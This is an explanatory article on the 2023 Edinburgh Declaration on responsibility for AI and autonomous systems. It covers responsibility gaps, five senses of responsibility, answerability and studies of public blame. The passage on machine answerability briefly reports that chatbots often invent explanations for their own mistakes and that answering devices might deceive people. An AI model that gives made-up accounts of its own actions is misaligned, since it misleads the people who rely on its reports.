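# The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI (2023)

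## Who made the declaration, and what problem were they trying to solve?

The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI is a short statement from July 2023 in which a group of UK researchers set out their shared views on responsibility for AI and autonomous systems (AI/AS). The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) defined autonomous systems as technologies that take in information about their surroundings, learn from it and decide what to do, with little or no human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones and some automated software. According to *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*, a web page from the research network Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), the declaration's makers came from computer science, robotics, philosophy, law and the social sciences. They worked in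 four projects within the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, which the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) paid for. The broad question across the projects was who is responsible when a machine acts without close human supervision and someone comes to harm.

### The responsibility gap

That question is harder than it looks because of what philosophers call the responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm and it seems that nobody can rightly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who moved into philosophy, described the gap in a 2004 paper. The Galway lecturer John Danaher called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (Irish Times, 2023), but by 2024 its publisher counted 383 citations.

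Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the traditional knowledge and control conditions, under which it is just to hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do about them. These conditions work well for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how the device will behave and, through the operating manual, in effect passes control to whoever switches it on. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Similarly, someone who burns the house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the fault lies with whoever made it.

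When people lose control over something, they also lose responsibility for it. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio in a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thought that such a loss was an accident, that nobody was responsible for it, and that society would absorb the cost.

Matthias then gives the vehicle a program that learns. It stores images of the terrain it crosses, with an estimate of how hard each kind was to cross, and uses these to pick its own route. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can point out that the algorithm was sensible and correctly written, and that the vehicle was acting on data it had gathered only after it reached Mars. In another of Matthias's cases, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour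 on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. In another, an advanced version of Sony's robot pet AIBO finds by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

On this account, better engineering would not remove the problem, because error is part of how some of these systems work. A system that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, and it can continue to do so while in service. A lift that has adapted to a week-long conference on floor 34 has to adapt again when the conference ends, and it will get some journeys wrong in the process. Its designers may be able to prove that its average performance will settle near the best possible, but that proof doesn't help determine who should answer for a particular failure.

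Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Blaming the makers or operators would be unfair to them. Blaming no one also seems unjust, at least when someone is hurt, because the injured child's parents have a complaint and no one to take it to. Matthias needed to defend this second claim more fully, since his own example of the technician in the sandstorm shows that people already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and one could treat the learning vehicle's accident the same way. He did add that such actions are becoming more common, and that if nobody ever answers for them, both moral practice and liability law begin to weaken. He deliberately treated the moral and legal questions together, whereas the Edinburgh Declaration later separated five senses of responsibility.

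An obvious reply is that anyone who chooses to sell or run a system they know to be unpredictable is gambling with other people's safety, and should answer for the harm it causes even if they could not have foreseen the particular accident. Matthias partly agreed. He accepted that a manufacturer who does not warn buyers about a lift's dangers may be responsible for selling it, but he distinguished this from responsibility for what the lift did on a given day. His main answer was that there is often no safer system to choose. He discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check every result would defeat the purpose, because if one were available nobody would need the program. In such a case society as a whole has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it seems harsh to blame a careful programmer for the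 errors.

That works for the clinic. It works much less well for the robot pet, which nobody needs, and only partly for the lift, since a lift running on a fixed program would mostly just be slower. So the reply seems right about a fair number of products, and the gap is most plausible where the system does a job that people can't easily do without.

Shannon Vallor, the Edinburgh philosopher who led one of the four TAS projects, gave a different answer to Riley in *AI & Taking Responsibility*, an episode of the programme's podcast recorded in May 2023. She said that the people who deploy these systems often lack insight into what the systems are doing and cannot control them in real time. They therefore fail the same two conditions as the makers. This answers the deployer reply more directly than the appeal to necessity does, although a critic can still say that the fault lies in deploying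 something you neither understand nor control.

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argued that nobody may be to blame for a harm from an autonomous machine, and that when someone is, the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They focus on whether people built the machine to a morally acceptable level of risk. The debate is still unsettled, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. By 2023, Matthias had turned his attention to power, telling The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

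### The funding call and the four teams

UKRI committed money to the question in February 2021. Its TAS programme already had a central hub, led from Southampton, and six research nodes, one each for trust, security, governance and regulation, resilience, functionality, and verification. The whole programme cost about £33 million. According to the TAS UseCase Library, one of the programme's surviving products, it involved more than 200 researchers at over 20 universities and ended in March 2025.

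Responsibility was not among the six topics, so UKRI (2021) was offering something new when it invited bids for up to £3 million. The money would fund up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each, starting on 1 January 2022 and running for 30 months. UKRI wanted design methods that would let people trace responsibility for a system's decisions and failures, and it wanted social scientists and humanities scholars in the teams. It asked for work on "responsibility as a property for autonomous systems", but Devitt (2022) reported that the researchers it funded thought responsibility was better understood as relational than as a property of an agent or a system. Devitt's account appears in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a chapter on military AI, a later version of which covers the declaration.

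At York, the safety researcher Ibrahim Habli led the project Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS). Engineers in high-risk industries already write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Habli's team wanted the same kind of document for responsibility. The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* calls it a responsibility assurance case, an argument that someone has fully traced and allocated responsibility for a system's decisions. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers worked on it together, using examples that included AI in diabetes care and automated driving. The University of York's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* put the award at £700,000 and quoted Habli as saying the work was "about trust and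 transparency not blame". In the same announcement, the ethicist Zoë Porter distinguished causal, role, moral and legal responsibility, which are four of the declaration's five senses, before the project had produced any results.

Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS), led by Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute, worked on the part of Matthias's problem that involves change over time. Some systems change after people start using them, through learning or software updates, and so do their surroundings. The team, which also included researchers from Leeds, York and University College London, worked mainly on self-driving vehicles. Kunze told Riley that they were generating rare and awkward road situations to test vehicles in simulation, because no set of training data can cover everything a car will encounter. They were also studying how to keep an argument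 for a vehicle's safety valid after its software or surroundings change, and what a driving test for a driverless car might look like. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*, they also planned a "map" of responsibility based on public and expert views.

According to the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy professor awarded EPSRC UKRI grant*, Vallor's project there, Making Systems Answer, proposed to bridge responsibility gaps by strengthening answerability, the ability to give people affected by a decision the response they are owed. Philosophers and cognitive scientists first studied how people answer to one another when they, too, act without full knowledge or control. The team then held focus groups in health, finance and government to learn what answers people expect. Finally, computer scientists were to turn the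 results into software. Hatherall (2023), in *Exploring stakeholder perspectives on autonomous systems answerability*, outlined a prototype "mediator" program intended to get round the obstacles inside organisations that stop the responsible humans from answering. Vallor was firm that software cannot be answerable by itself, and the "system" in the project's title includes the people and organisations around the code.

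The University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines* puts this project's funding at just over £559,000, while Edinburgh Innovations' *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems* puts it at £690,000. The most likely explanation is a difference in accounting, because UKRI's call paid 80% of a project's full economic cost. The three sums in the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer* add up to £699,602, and 80% of that is £559,682. The £690,000 would then be the full cost, loosely rounded. York's £700,000 is probably a full-cost figure too, in which case the two grants were almost the same size.

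RAi UK counts four teams at the Edinburgh meeting, but the podcast features only the three projects above, and the Responsible Technology Institute spoke of only three awards. The fourth team was very probably Computational Agent Responsibility, a joint project of Manchester and Leeds. The University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* describes a plan to build a framework for the responsibility of autonomous systems that philosophers could justify, programmers could implement and engineers could verify. One hope was that a machine might use a formal representation of its responsibilities when deciding what to do. The University of Leeds' *Computational Agent Responsibility* lists the philosopher Helen Beebee as co-investigator and gives an end date of 30 June 2024, exactly when a 30-month grant from the call would have ended. The Computational Agent Responsibility project's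 *Formalising Responsibility*, a workshop announcement, adds that the money came from UKRI.

However, UKRI required its grant holders to mention the TAS programme in their project titles and on their websites, and these pages do not mention it. Still, the dates, funder and subject all fit, and no other project is an obvious candidate.

### The meeting in Edinburgh

The four teams met in Edinburgh on 10 July 2023, eighteen months into their grants, to share preliminary findings and see whether their very different approaches had anything in common. The declaration records the common ground they found. RAi UK reports that they hoped to start a wider conversation about what matters most when people talk about "responsible AI". They also promised an expanded version with concrete examples. Devitt dates the declaration to 14 July, presumably the day it came out.

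No published account of the declaration lists its signatories, so it is unclear exactly who signed it. Devitt cites Vallor alone as the author. RAi UK describes a collaboration among the TAS researchers who work on responsibility but doesn't name them. Vallor, Habli and Kunze led three of the projects behind the declaration, but this doesn't show that they signed it.

According to a notice on the RAi UK page, the researchers were not necessarily speaking for the TAS programme as a whole, or for its partners and universities. The partners included the NHS and the self-driving car company Wayve, which were working with York, and the Scottish Government's Digital Directorate, which was working with Edinburgh. The declaration did not commit any of them, or UKRI, to anything.

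## What does the declaration say responsibility is?

This account relies on published descriptions of the declaration, chiefly Kate Devitt's chapter on military AI. According to Devitt, the researchers distinguished five senses of the word "responsibility". They also saw responsibility as relational, meaning that one party owes it to another.

### Five senses of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for an accident can mean quite different things. Devitt gives a question for each of the declaration's five senses, in roughly these words:

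- Causal responsibility: which event brought this one about?
- Moral responsibility: who is accountable or answerable for it?
- Legal responsibility: who is liable for it, or will be?
- Role responsibility: whose duty was it, or is it now, to do something?
- Virtue responsibility: how far can people trust this person or organisation?

Someone or something can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Ice on a runway can cause a crash, but it can't be legally liable. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness without having been careless. A lifeguard has a duty to swimmers even if none of them gets into trouble. Unlike the other senses, virtue isn't tied to a particular event, so a customer can sensibly wonder how trustworthy a company is even if it has never had an accident.

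UKRI's funding call had named role, moral, causal and liability responsibility as possible topics, but not virtue. The list was only illustrative, so the omission matters less than UKRI's instruction not to concentrate on general approaches to "responsible research and innovation", a field concerned with how people ought to develop new technology. UKRI wanted methods made specifically for autonomous systems. By including virtue, the researchers brought back some of what the call had set aside.

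### Responsible to whom?

On the view that Devitt reports, responsibility is like a debt, which must be owed to someone, rather than a property that an agent has on its own. So before calling an isolated agent responsible, one should ask about the context, whom the agent is responsible to, and how that responsibility shows up when people make decisions.

If responsibility were a property of a system, engineers could in principle build it in, test for it and ship it with the product. But if it is a relation, the same software can be part of a responsible arrangement in one place and an irresponsible one in another, and inspecting the code would not reveal the difference. For example, two hospitals might use the same diagnostic program, but in one a doctor can explain a surprising result to the patient and correct a mistake, while in the other nobody can.

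The declaration differs from the funding call, which spoke of a "property", but less than that word suggests. UKRI also wrote that ideas of responsibility depend heavily on "the context, application and users", and it wanted to know what responsibility means for a system's makers and operators. The researchers took this further and were also interested in people who do not make, operate or use the system, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

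In a passage Devitt quotes, the declaration describes what the parties owe each other as "ongoing, evolving duties of care". The public rightly expects these duties, and people, organisations and institutions must fulfil them to protect the particular relationships that they and AI/AS are part of. The word "rightly" means that a company doesn't owe its customers less because they have learned to expect little.

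A duty of care in the declaration's sense applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Assigning fault, by contrast, starts from a harm and ends once investigators have found who did wrong or given up. A firm that ignores reports of near misses is failing the people it puts at risk, even if no accident follows. The duty also changes with the system, so a manufacturer that alters a car's behaviour through a software update may owe its passengers a new warning. Paying compensation doesn't end the duty, because other people are still travelling in the same cars.

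The law has long recognised that some relationships create duties nobody wrote down, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that the developers of AI assistants have such duties. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over another person's affairs and must use it loyally. On this argument, a developer makes an undertaking to users through the way it designs the assistant, and the undertaking can bind it even if the contract denies this. Because the developer has such wide discretion, its duties have to be open-ended standards rather than a list of specific rules. This is close to the declaration's idea of responsibility, but it covers only users who rely on a product, and many of the people whom an autonomous system might hurt have never used it.

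### The York framework

One of the teams behind the declaration later produced a much more detailed account of responsibility, and it made different choices. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, action or omission, whether by a machine or by people, or it can be a consequence such as an injury. The team then sets out four core senses of "responsible", which draw on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and gives tests for each:

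- An actor is causally responsible if it was *a* cause, even if it was not the main one. The suggested test is to take a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and see whether the set would still be enough without this one. If it wouldn't, the condition was a cause.
- Role responsibility covers tasks, moral duties and legal duties. Whoever assigns one should make it clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the actor's other duties.
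- Legal liability may be criminal or civil. For negligence, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused harm of a kind that the duty covered.
- Moral responsibility has two levels. An outcome is attributable to actors who helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are also accountable, and so deserve blame, if they fell short of a duty or of the care that people generally expect.

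Moral responsibility therefore still requires the knowledge and control that troubled Matthias. An AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but the York team holds that it can't have duties, liability or moral responsibility. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, which rules out legal duties and liability. The team also holds that AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act differently.

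Porter and colleagues also describe responsibility as a relation, but between an actor and an occurrence. They acknowledge responsibility *to others* as a further element, but chose not to include it directly because they regard it as implicit. A legal duty of care, for example, is always owed to somebody. They also leave virtue out of the core, although they discuss it at some length. They connect it with serious efforts to meet one's moral duties, and note that it is more open-ended than a role and that people take it on voluntarily. It also fits the formula badly, because being trustworthy is not the same as being responsible for an occurrence. Both omissions seem reasonable in a tool that engineers and lawyers will use to draw diagrams of accidents. Still, much careful work on responsibility can apparently go ahead without the declaration's central claim.

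### A collision at sea

The York team tested its framework on an imaginary accident. A crewless cargo ship is sailing between two ports, controlled by an operator on shore. The operator sees that it is heading for a crewed ship, but the connection drops before they can change its course. The crewless ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining hard, and salt has built up on the cameras because they have not been properly maintained. The collision-avoidance software can handle some loss of image quality, but not this much, and it fails to identify the other ship in time. The other ship's crew expect the crewless ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. When they realise that it won't, it is too late to get out of the way. Several of them die, and fuel spills into the sea.

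Porter and colleagues analysed the case using their own four senses of responsibility. The next paragraphs apply the declaration's five questions to it only as an illustration, which neither they nor Devitt did.

The collision had many causes, including the lost connection, the dirty cameras, the software's failure and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the system was safe to install. The York team does not rank them.

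The role question also has many answers. Porter and colleagues assume that the communications provider, the operator, the ship's owner and the various manufacturers all had legal duties to prevent failures like these. Since they wrote, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, reports that it took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not yet mandatory. Under the code, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. The role would now belong to a named person, but naming someone is not enough under the York team's test of whether a role is achievable, because a master on shore who has lost the signal can't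 steer the ship. The code also leaves the legal question open, since it does not determine civil or criminal liability, as da Luz notes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*.

On liability, Porter and colleagues suppose that a claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds. They point out that lawyers may prefer to build a case around the cameras, because it is much easier to prove someone neglected a camera than to trace a software failure to a person or company. Prosecutors might also consider manslaughter charges if someone's negligence was gross. Under English law, the owner could be guilty of an offence simply because the ship broke the collision rules, unless the owner could show that it took all reasonable precautions.

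The operator seems to bear fairly little moral blame. They could not send a command without a connection, so that failure isn't attributable to them, but they may still have done wrong if they could have warned the other ship and didn't. The owner seems more to blame, since it could probably have foreseen that badly maintained cameras would raise the risk of a collision. It is harder to say whether the manufacturer should have foreseen that its software would fail in these conditions.

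That leaves virtue, which the story doesn't give enough information to judge. One set of dirty cameras is weak evidence about the owner's character. To judge how trustworthy the owner is, one would want to know whether its other ships were in the same state, whether staff could report problems without being punished, and what it did after the accident. A port deciding whether to let in the owner's other ships would have good reason to look into these things, though an investigator who only wanted to explain this collision might never look into most of them.

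### Does the relational claim help?

Asking whom each party was responsible to doesn't seem to change any of these verdicts. The obvious answer is the seafarers' families and anyone who depends on the polluted water, but the manufacturer still pays and the owner is still to blame. Lawyers already ask the question where it makes a legal difference. For example, a company that sold a faulty part to the software developer has broken its contract with the developer but, except in very limited cases, owes the seafarers nothing under that contract. The seafarers would have to show that the company owed them a separate duty of care.

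The word "relationship" also raises a problem. The dead seafarers had no dealings with the manufacturer and had probably never heard of it. If being at risk from someone's product counts as a relationship, the relational claim is close to the familiar idea that people shouldn't endanger others. If a relationship requires more, the claim leaves out the people who died. Even *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which defends a relational view of trust in AI, reports that people rarely turn such views into principles that developers or regulators could act on.

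One possible reply is that talk of responsibility often hides who owes what. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) found that about a fifth of the obligations in research on generative AI in higher education were impersonal. About half fell on abstractions like "policy" or "assessment", and the companies that supply the AI were almost absent. "Responsible use" puts duties on students and leaves out the choices that suppliers and universities make. The York formula would also correct this fault, because filling in "Actor A" requires naming someone.

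A better reply is that the relational question is most useful before an accident. Before the first voyage, the owner could have asked what it owed to the crews of other ships. Those crews would need to know when a nearby vessel had lost contact with its operator and was steering itself. In the York story they have no way to find out, because the tracking system gives a ship's position, course and speed but not what it will do next. An automatic warning would have been an obvious solution. Someone who started by listing the components and asking who was in charge of each could easily have missed it, since no component had the job of giving a warning. The York team says that its framework can also be used in advance, and a careful user might have spotted the gap. But the relational question leads more directly to the gap because it starts with the people at risk.

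The declaration still doesn't say which of the many parties should do the work. Vallor proposed a rule for this in *Who is Responsible for 'Responsible AI'?*, a talk on the wider AI industry, though there is no sign that it was part of the declaration. She said that duties of care should go to the most powerful actors, and that we should look for those with the knowledge and power to do something different. In the ship case, this points to the owner and the manufacturer rather than the operator, who had no signal and probably no say in how the vessel was built or maintained.

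Knowledge and power are very close to Matthias's two conditions, but here the owner only needs to know about and control the arrangements around the software, such as how often someone cleans the cameras and what happens when the connection drops. That is much easier than predicting or controlling each thing the software does, and it closes the responsibility gap for a lot of what went wrong in this story. If the cameras had been spotless and the software had still failed in a way nobody could reasonably have planned for, the families would still want someone to respond to them, and it would be unclear under the rule who should.

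## Why put vulnerability and answerability ahead of blame?

Eleven months after the declaration came out, two Edinburgh philosophers published a detailed defence of relational responsibility. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, argued that the main trouble with AI/AS is a shortage of people who have to face those they harm. The argument is their own, and the other researchers behind the declaration may not accept all of it. It runs as follows:

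1. People often act without full knowledge or control, so these failings can't be what is special about AI/AS.
2. Holding people responsible is justified because it helps to make them more responsible in future.
3. It can only do this if they are exposed to the response of the person they harmed.
4. Machines aren't exposed in this way, and the humans who work with them are usually too many and too far away.

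### Knowledge and control

Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap because their makers and operators can't fully predict or control them. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people can't fully predict or control themselves either. They cite psychological research in which stereotypes, hunger and tiredness swayed people's choices without their noticing. In one experiment, people shown a national flag too briefly to notice it later voted for more centrist parties. People also often invent reasons for what they did.

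The flag experiment is weak evidence, and Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such results replicate. But the argument doesn't depend on it. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may never work out why, and few people would think this excuses the doctor from speaking to the patient.

This may not answer Matthias. He asked whom it would be fair to blame, and a doctor who has to speak to the patient may not be to blame for anything. Matthias could accept the example and say that the responsibility gap he describes remains. So Vallor and Vierkant go too far when they call knowledge and control a "red herring", especially as they accept that AI/AS can make both problems worse. They do show that someone can lack both knowledge and control and still owe the injured person something.

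### Why hold anyone responsible?

In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson suggested looking at how people treat one another before trying to define a responsible person. People resent injuries, feel grateful for kindness and grow indignant on behalf of others. Philosophers call these feelings the reactive attitudes.

Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, whose work Vallor and Vierkant build on, asked what reactive attitudes such as resentment achieve. On their view, acting responsibly is a skill that people learn from others' reactions and can't keep up alone. Vallor and Vierkant say it is like mountain biking, which takes practice, and unlike being lactose intolerant. When someone resents what you did, you find out what you overlooked and have a reason to look out for it next time. You can learn this way even if you have no idea why you did it. On this account, holding you responsible is fair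 as long as you are able to improve.

Vulnerability matters because someone who feels and loses nothing when the injured person is angry will learn little from the anger. People who abuse their power over others risk shame, guilt and exclusion, and Vallor and Vierkant think these risks help restrain them. The injured person has duties too, such as listening to the answer and treating whoever gives it with respect.

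### The borrowed car

Suppose you borrow a friend's car, park it safely, and see a passing car sideswipe it. When you return it, your friend assumes you caused the damage. Once you explain what happened, she has no reason to be angry with you, but you can't just hand over the keys and leave. She trusted you with the car, so you owe her an account of what you saw and probably some help with the police report.

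People can be answerable without being blamed. Vallor and Vierkant follow the legal philosopher Antony Duff in counting many things as answers. An explanation is one, but an injured person may care more about an apology, a remedy or a change in how things are done. This is useful for AI because often nobody can explain why a system did what it did. A hospital that can't say why its software failed can still apologise, pay for further treatment and stop using the software.

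Vallor and Vierkant require that these answers come from someone whose own agency was involved in the harm in some appropriate way, even if that person did nothing wrong. An apology from a passer-by, for example, would be worthless to the hospital's patient.

### Three wrong diagnoses

Vallor and Vierkant compare three versions of a diagnostic error that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician makes the diagnosis and can't explain afterwards why it was wrong. The clinician and the patient still both know that the clinician has to answer for it. The clinician's reputation and livelihood are at stake, and the patient's distress may lead the clinician to check more guesses with a colleague in future.

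Now suppose the patient uploads some lab results and an autonomous system returns the diagnosis. A medical professional occasionally checks a sample of the system's results but never sees patients. This evaluator works on a team with software engineers and data scientists, who haven't met the patient either. The patient doesn't know whom to ask, and the evaluator may not think that replying is part of the job. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, because nobody the patient trusted has to face the patient in turn. It is a case of the many hands problem, in which so many people each contribute a little that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Corporations and bureaucracies had this problem long before AI.

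Finally, suppose a single medic invented, built and deployed the system. The medic may understand why it failed no better than the evaluator does, but Vallor and Vierkant think the medic plainly has to answer for it. They conclude that the evaluator's case is a problem of many hands rather than of knowledge and control.

That conclusion is a little hasty, because the lone inventor also had far more control than the evaluator. The inventor chose the design, decided how much testing was enough and could have withdrawn the system at any time. A defender of Matthias could say that we expect the inventor to answer because of this control. A cleaner comparison would leave the team as it was but have one member agree beforehand to answer every patient the system misdiagnoses. If that closed the gap, control over the system couldn't have been what was missing.

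Doctors could be good candidates for this job. Giubilini (2025) points out in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* that they accept special duties when they enter the profession, including a duty of care. A hospital could therefore have a doctor deliver the system's diagnosis and answer for it.

### The airline desk

That arrangement would fail if the doctor could only pass on the result. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. A decade ago, they write, the agent could call the operations team and argue the passenger's case. Today the agent may only be able to point to an app. The passenger is angry but knows that the agent didn't cause the problem and can't fix it. The agent still has to face the anger, which helps neither of them. Vallor and Vierkant think this also wrongs the agent, who can't act responsibly in a situation that calls for it.

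Whoever answers must therefore be able to act as well as be exposed. This fits Vallor's view that duties of care should go to those with the knowledge and power to act. According to CETEP, a Prague ethics centre, Vierkant argued in 2025 that users often can't properly answer for an AI system because they had no part in shaping its behaviour. A doctor whose hospital bought its diagnostic software could well be in this position.

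Vallor and Vierkant expect AI to produce many more such cases, since it usually automates parts of a job and leaves the rest to people. For example, the judges of an art prize might let an algorithm narrow down the entries before they look at any. They would still be formally responsible for the choice of winner, although they had never seen most of the entries. Vallor and Vierkant also say that artists who use image generators tend to dismiss complaints that the tools copy other people's work, when the same artists would be ashamed to be caught copying it themselves. Their only evidence for this is online conversations, but the claim is plausible.

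### Could a machine answer for itself?

Daniel Tigard, who works on the ethics of technology, is more hopeful about the machines. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he proposed building some devices to recognise when a person demands an answer and to supply one. For example, an elderly woman whose lights have dimmed could ask her robotic assistant why, and it would tell her that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. Tigard doesn't think this would make the robot a moral agent, and he warns that such devices might deceive people. He mainly wants people to understand the technology around them.

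Vallor and Vierkant are open to such devices but object that holding someone responsible involves more than exchanging information. The robot can't feel the woman's anger or be moved by it, but the dimmed lights haven't injured her, and information may be all she wants. The objection is stronger when someone gets hurt. The information may also be unreliable, since Vallor and Vierkant note that chatbots often make up explanations for their own mistakes. *Should Care Robots Answer?*, a later paper, includes sincerity among its requirements for answerability, and a fluent reply doesn't show that a robot is sincere.

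Tigard has also argued that there is no responsibility gap at all. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) summarises the reasoning. If we can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target either, it was a mistake to demand that anyone be responsible. This reasoning leaves out the remote evaluator's patient, who complains that somebody should have had the job of answering and nobody did. Tigard adds that we can demand that systems do better in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* replies that debugging a faulty network does nothing to control the risk that developers will release unsafe products.

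Dane Leigh Gogoshin, a philosopher at Helsinki, went further than Tigard. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), she argued that a robot would be morally responsible if it could reliably follow moral rules. Her reason is that blame and praise shape only behaviour. If someone promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match, the friend's resentment stings, which gives him a reason to keep his promises. But the sting isn't why breaking a promise is wrong. Since nobody can see another person's motives directly, people who blame and praise others can't demand much more than good conduct, and a robot might manage that.

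Gogoshin accepts that robots can't feel guilt or suffer from punishment, but replies that being responsible is different from being a suitable target for blame. Vallor and Vierkant reject her account because they think holding people responsible is meant to develop their understanding of moral reasons. A machine that doesn't understand the reasons behind the feedback can't develop that understanding, however well its engineers adjust its behaviour. They borrow a comparison with an asteroid, which isn't responsible just because someone can steer it away from Earth.

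This seems right about machines, but it doesn't deal with what Gogoshin says about people. If resentment mainly teaches people to avoid resentment, it may not make them more responsible. The patient's anger could make the clinician more careful, or just more defensive. Vallor and Vierkant say that reactions can help if they are proportionate and aimed at the right person, but give no evidence of how often reactions do help. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, points to research on the harm blame does. She concludes that the system of blame and praise is deeply flawed, and that AI doesn't threaten anything in it that we ought to care about.

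Vallor and Vierkant also think the practice would be valuable even if fines or regulation could make people behave just as well, because facing one another after a harm helps people understand themselves, trust others and care about them. Someone who doubts that anger, shame and other reactive attitudes have these effects will see much less to lose in replacing the practice. *Responsibility gaps and technology* also identifies the significance of these attitudes as a key question in the debate.

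### Does the public want blame?

Gogoshin also thinks people should resist the urge to retaliate, which could be difficult. In 2016 Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a machine did but nobody deserves to be punished. People might then pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the law.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people in the US, Japan and Germany assign responsibility in such a case. They recruited 398 people online and analysed answers from 307, excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. Everyone read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the others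 it was EMEX2, an AI able to make its own decisions. Participants rated how wrong the bombing was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, Woods, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and not clearly different from the midpoint in Japan. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods. The table gives these two differences in responsibility in standard deviations, where 0.5 usually counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

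| Country | Participants | Human pilot rated above AI pilot | General rated higher with AI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human and AI versions in any country. People seem to have shifted some responsibility from the pilot to the general, with little of it lost. They still rated the general with an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot. Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, but participants in their study held the general with an AI pilot more responsible than the general with a human pilot.

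Kneer and Christen take the results as support for Danaher. The results suggest that people want somebody to be responsible, and that some will hold a machine responsible even though it can't respond to them. They are weaker evidence that people want punishment, because the questions were about responsibility and didn't mention punishment. The questions also didn't cover whether an explanation or an apology would have been enough. The story describes a deliberate massacre, the sort of case where people are most likely to want blame, while the victim of an honest misdiagnosis might want something else.

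### Too many people to answer

Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher in Hamburg, agrees that answerability matters more than blame but thinks AI produces too much answerability. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argued that you must answer for a harm if you helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if you did nothing wrong. His main example, which comes from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Giubilini reports that Kiener thinks you don't have to answer for a vase that breaks when you open a door on it, because you had no duty to guard against breaking vases.

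Many of the people who work on an AI system meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up a self-driving car. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused this alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, and so must any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. They all have this duty regardless of how much they contributed, though the amount may affect how strong it is.

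Nobody could realistically make all these people answer, and it would be unfair to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that some could volunteer, which would give others permission to hold them to account without treating them unjustly. Vallor and Vierkant had already objected that an earlier version of this idea doesn't fully explain why it matters *who* takes responsibility. Kiener also thinks that once a fair system of answering is in place, blame is needed only if an inquiry finds fault. Vallor and Vierkant give the reactive attitudes a larger role because they rely on them to motivate people to improve.

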